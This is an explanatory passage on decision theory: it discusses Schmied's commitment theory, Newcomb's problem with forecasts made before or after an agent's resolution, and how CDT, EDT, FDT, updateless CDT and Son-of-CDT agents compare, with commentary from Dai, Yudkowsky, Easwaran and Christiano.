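A reader of Schmied's post wrote a different ending for Bomb*, in which the agent suspects she never committed firmly enough and takes the safe box. Suppose that beforehand she is 99.9% sure her commitment would hold. The chance of a bomb is one in a trillion trillion if the commitment would hold, and a bomb is almost certain if it would not. Once she sees the bomb, the probability that her commitment will hold falls to about one in a billion trillion, so she should expect to take the safe box. This does not settle what she ought to do, but it makes Schmied's ending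 extremely unlikely.

Wei Dai, whose 2009 post began updateless decision theory, objected that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too soon. In Dai's view, rationality concerns what people should do, and a central aim of this family of theories is to find an account on which people should always do what is rational. Until such an account was ruled out, he did not want to concede that people should make themselves irrational. He also feared that winning more supporters through that concession would cause more confusion later.

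Schmied answered that it can help to agree on smaller claims before arguing about the deepest ones. He also said he could describe his proposal as a second facet of rationality. That would let him keep calling Fiona's act rational, but he would have to say what a person should do when the two facets conflict.

Schmied prefers a different view to commitment theory. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a summary of the series that includes the post, he presents commitment theory as a starting point. He thinks the full view makes sense only with metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend.

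### A forecast older than the commitment

Suppose a predictor examines Carl on Monday, Carl makes his resolution on Wednesday, and on Friday he faces Newcomb's original problem, with an opaque box. Nothing he resolves on Wednesday can affect Monday's forecast, so he values resolving to take both boxes at $1,000 more than resolving to take one. By his own theory, therefore, the best resolution includes an exception for forecasts already made. A predictor who foresees this on Monday leaves the opaque box empty.

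If the predictor instead examines him on Thursday, his resolution can cause her to fill the box, so he resolves to take one box and gains $979,000 on average. Some writers imagine Carl as a program that rewrites its own code in this way, and call the new program Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate an agent like Fiona in a large class of problems. For Carl, that class does not include Monday's forecast.

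The table shows each agent's choice when the box is opaque and the predictor works out how the agent will reason. Under updateless CDT, which MacDermott and colleagues describe, the agent chooses the decision rule with the best causal effects, including effects on a predictor who has already examined it.

| | Forecast on Thursday | Forecast on Monday | Forecast before the agent's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
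| Carl, if he never rewrites himself | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Carl, if he rewrites himself on Wednesday | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| A follower of updateless CDT | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Eve (EDT) | One box | One box | One box |
| Fiona (FDT) | One box | One box | One box |

An agent who follows updateless CDT takes both boxes in the last column because the predictor used facts from before she had any decision rule. When she imagines a different rule in her brain, she imagines changes only to what comes after it. Fiona takes one box in every column because the output of her decision function isn't tied to a particular time.

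If the predictor examines Fiona after she commits herself, ordinary causation fully explains why the commitment benefits her, without any claim about the past. If the predictor made its forecast before she committed, she cannot say that her commitment caused it to fill the box. She needs the claim that the earlier forecast depends on what her decision function yields.

Carl might not be able to make a resolution with such a precise exception. Suppose he can only commit himself to one-boxing in general or not at all. Let *t* be the chance that he will face a 99% accurate forecast made after he commits himself, and *m* the chance that he will face one made before. By his own causal reckoning, he should commit himself if:

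> *t* × $979,000 > *m* × $1,000

So he makes the general commitment unless old forecasts are more than 979 times as likely as new ones. Once committed, he will take one box on Friday even if the forecast dates from Monday. If the predictor foresaw his commitment, he will find the million in the box, although by his own theory the commitment did not cause it to be there.

In a comment on Schmied's post, Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent that makes a grand commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT. He added that such an agent loses every race to commit first. This is presumably because it treats commitments others made before its own as facts it cannot affect.

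### Whether the two sides answer different questions

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who has written papers on FDT, commented that CDT and FDT may both be right, with CDT identifying the rational act and FDT the rational decision algorithm. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act, though people naively expect it to. He compares this with the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism.

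Schmied disagreed, because defenders of FDT claim that the act itself is correct. Yudkowsky also rejected the description. He said that FDT evaluates the possible outputs of a fixed algorithm, not algorithms the agent could exchange for others, and that the agent determines the output by deliberating.

Schmied quotes a related view from the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is semantic, about what decision theory is for and what words such as "right" mean. A comment on the older post about Rachel and Irene instead describes Yudkowsky's theory as more or less CDT with a different account of counterfactuals.

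Easwaran's diagnosis is incomplete. Carl and Fiona disagree about whether Monday's forecast depends on the algorithm's output, as well as about whether to assess acts or algorithms. So even when Carl chooses among algorithms on Wednesday, he still prefers one that takes both of Friday's boxes. The disagreement over what to assess may still explain much of the argument about the hitchhiker, whom the driver examines after she has had time to become trustworthy.

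The same disagreement arises without an early forecast when an agent faces people who reason as she does. The Arbital entry *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests that voting may be the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably includes people similar to the voter. If Carl resolves on Wednesday to vote, he does not cause those people to vote, so his early commitment gives him no new reason to vote. Fiona may have such a reason if their decisions depend on the same function as hers. Schmied treats this as a separate question about counterfactuals, which commitment theory leaves open.

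He thinks people face "basically no Son-of-CDT issue". The issue would arise only if somebody had modelled a person before she made the commitment, accurately enough to tell whether she would later adopt FDT or only make the great commitment. He finds this hard to imagine because the two are so similar, and he expects the same of almost all other agents. This is plausible for human predictors. An old friend may foresee that somebody will keep her promises, but is unlikely to foresee whether a resolution she has not yet made will include an exception for forecasts made before it.
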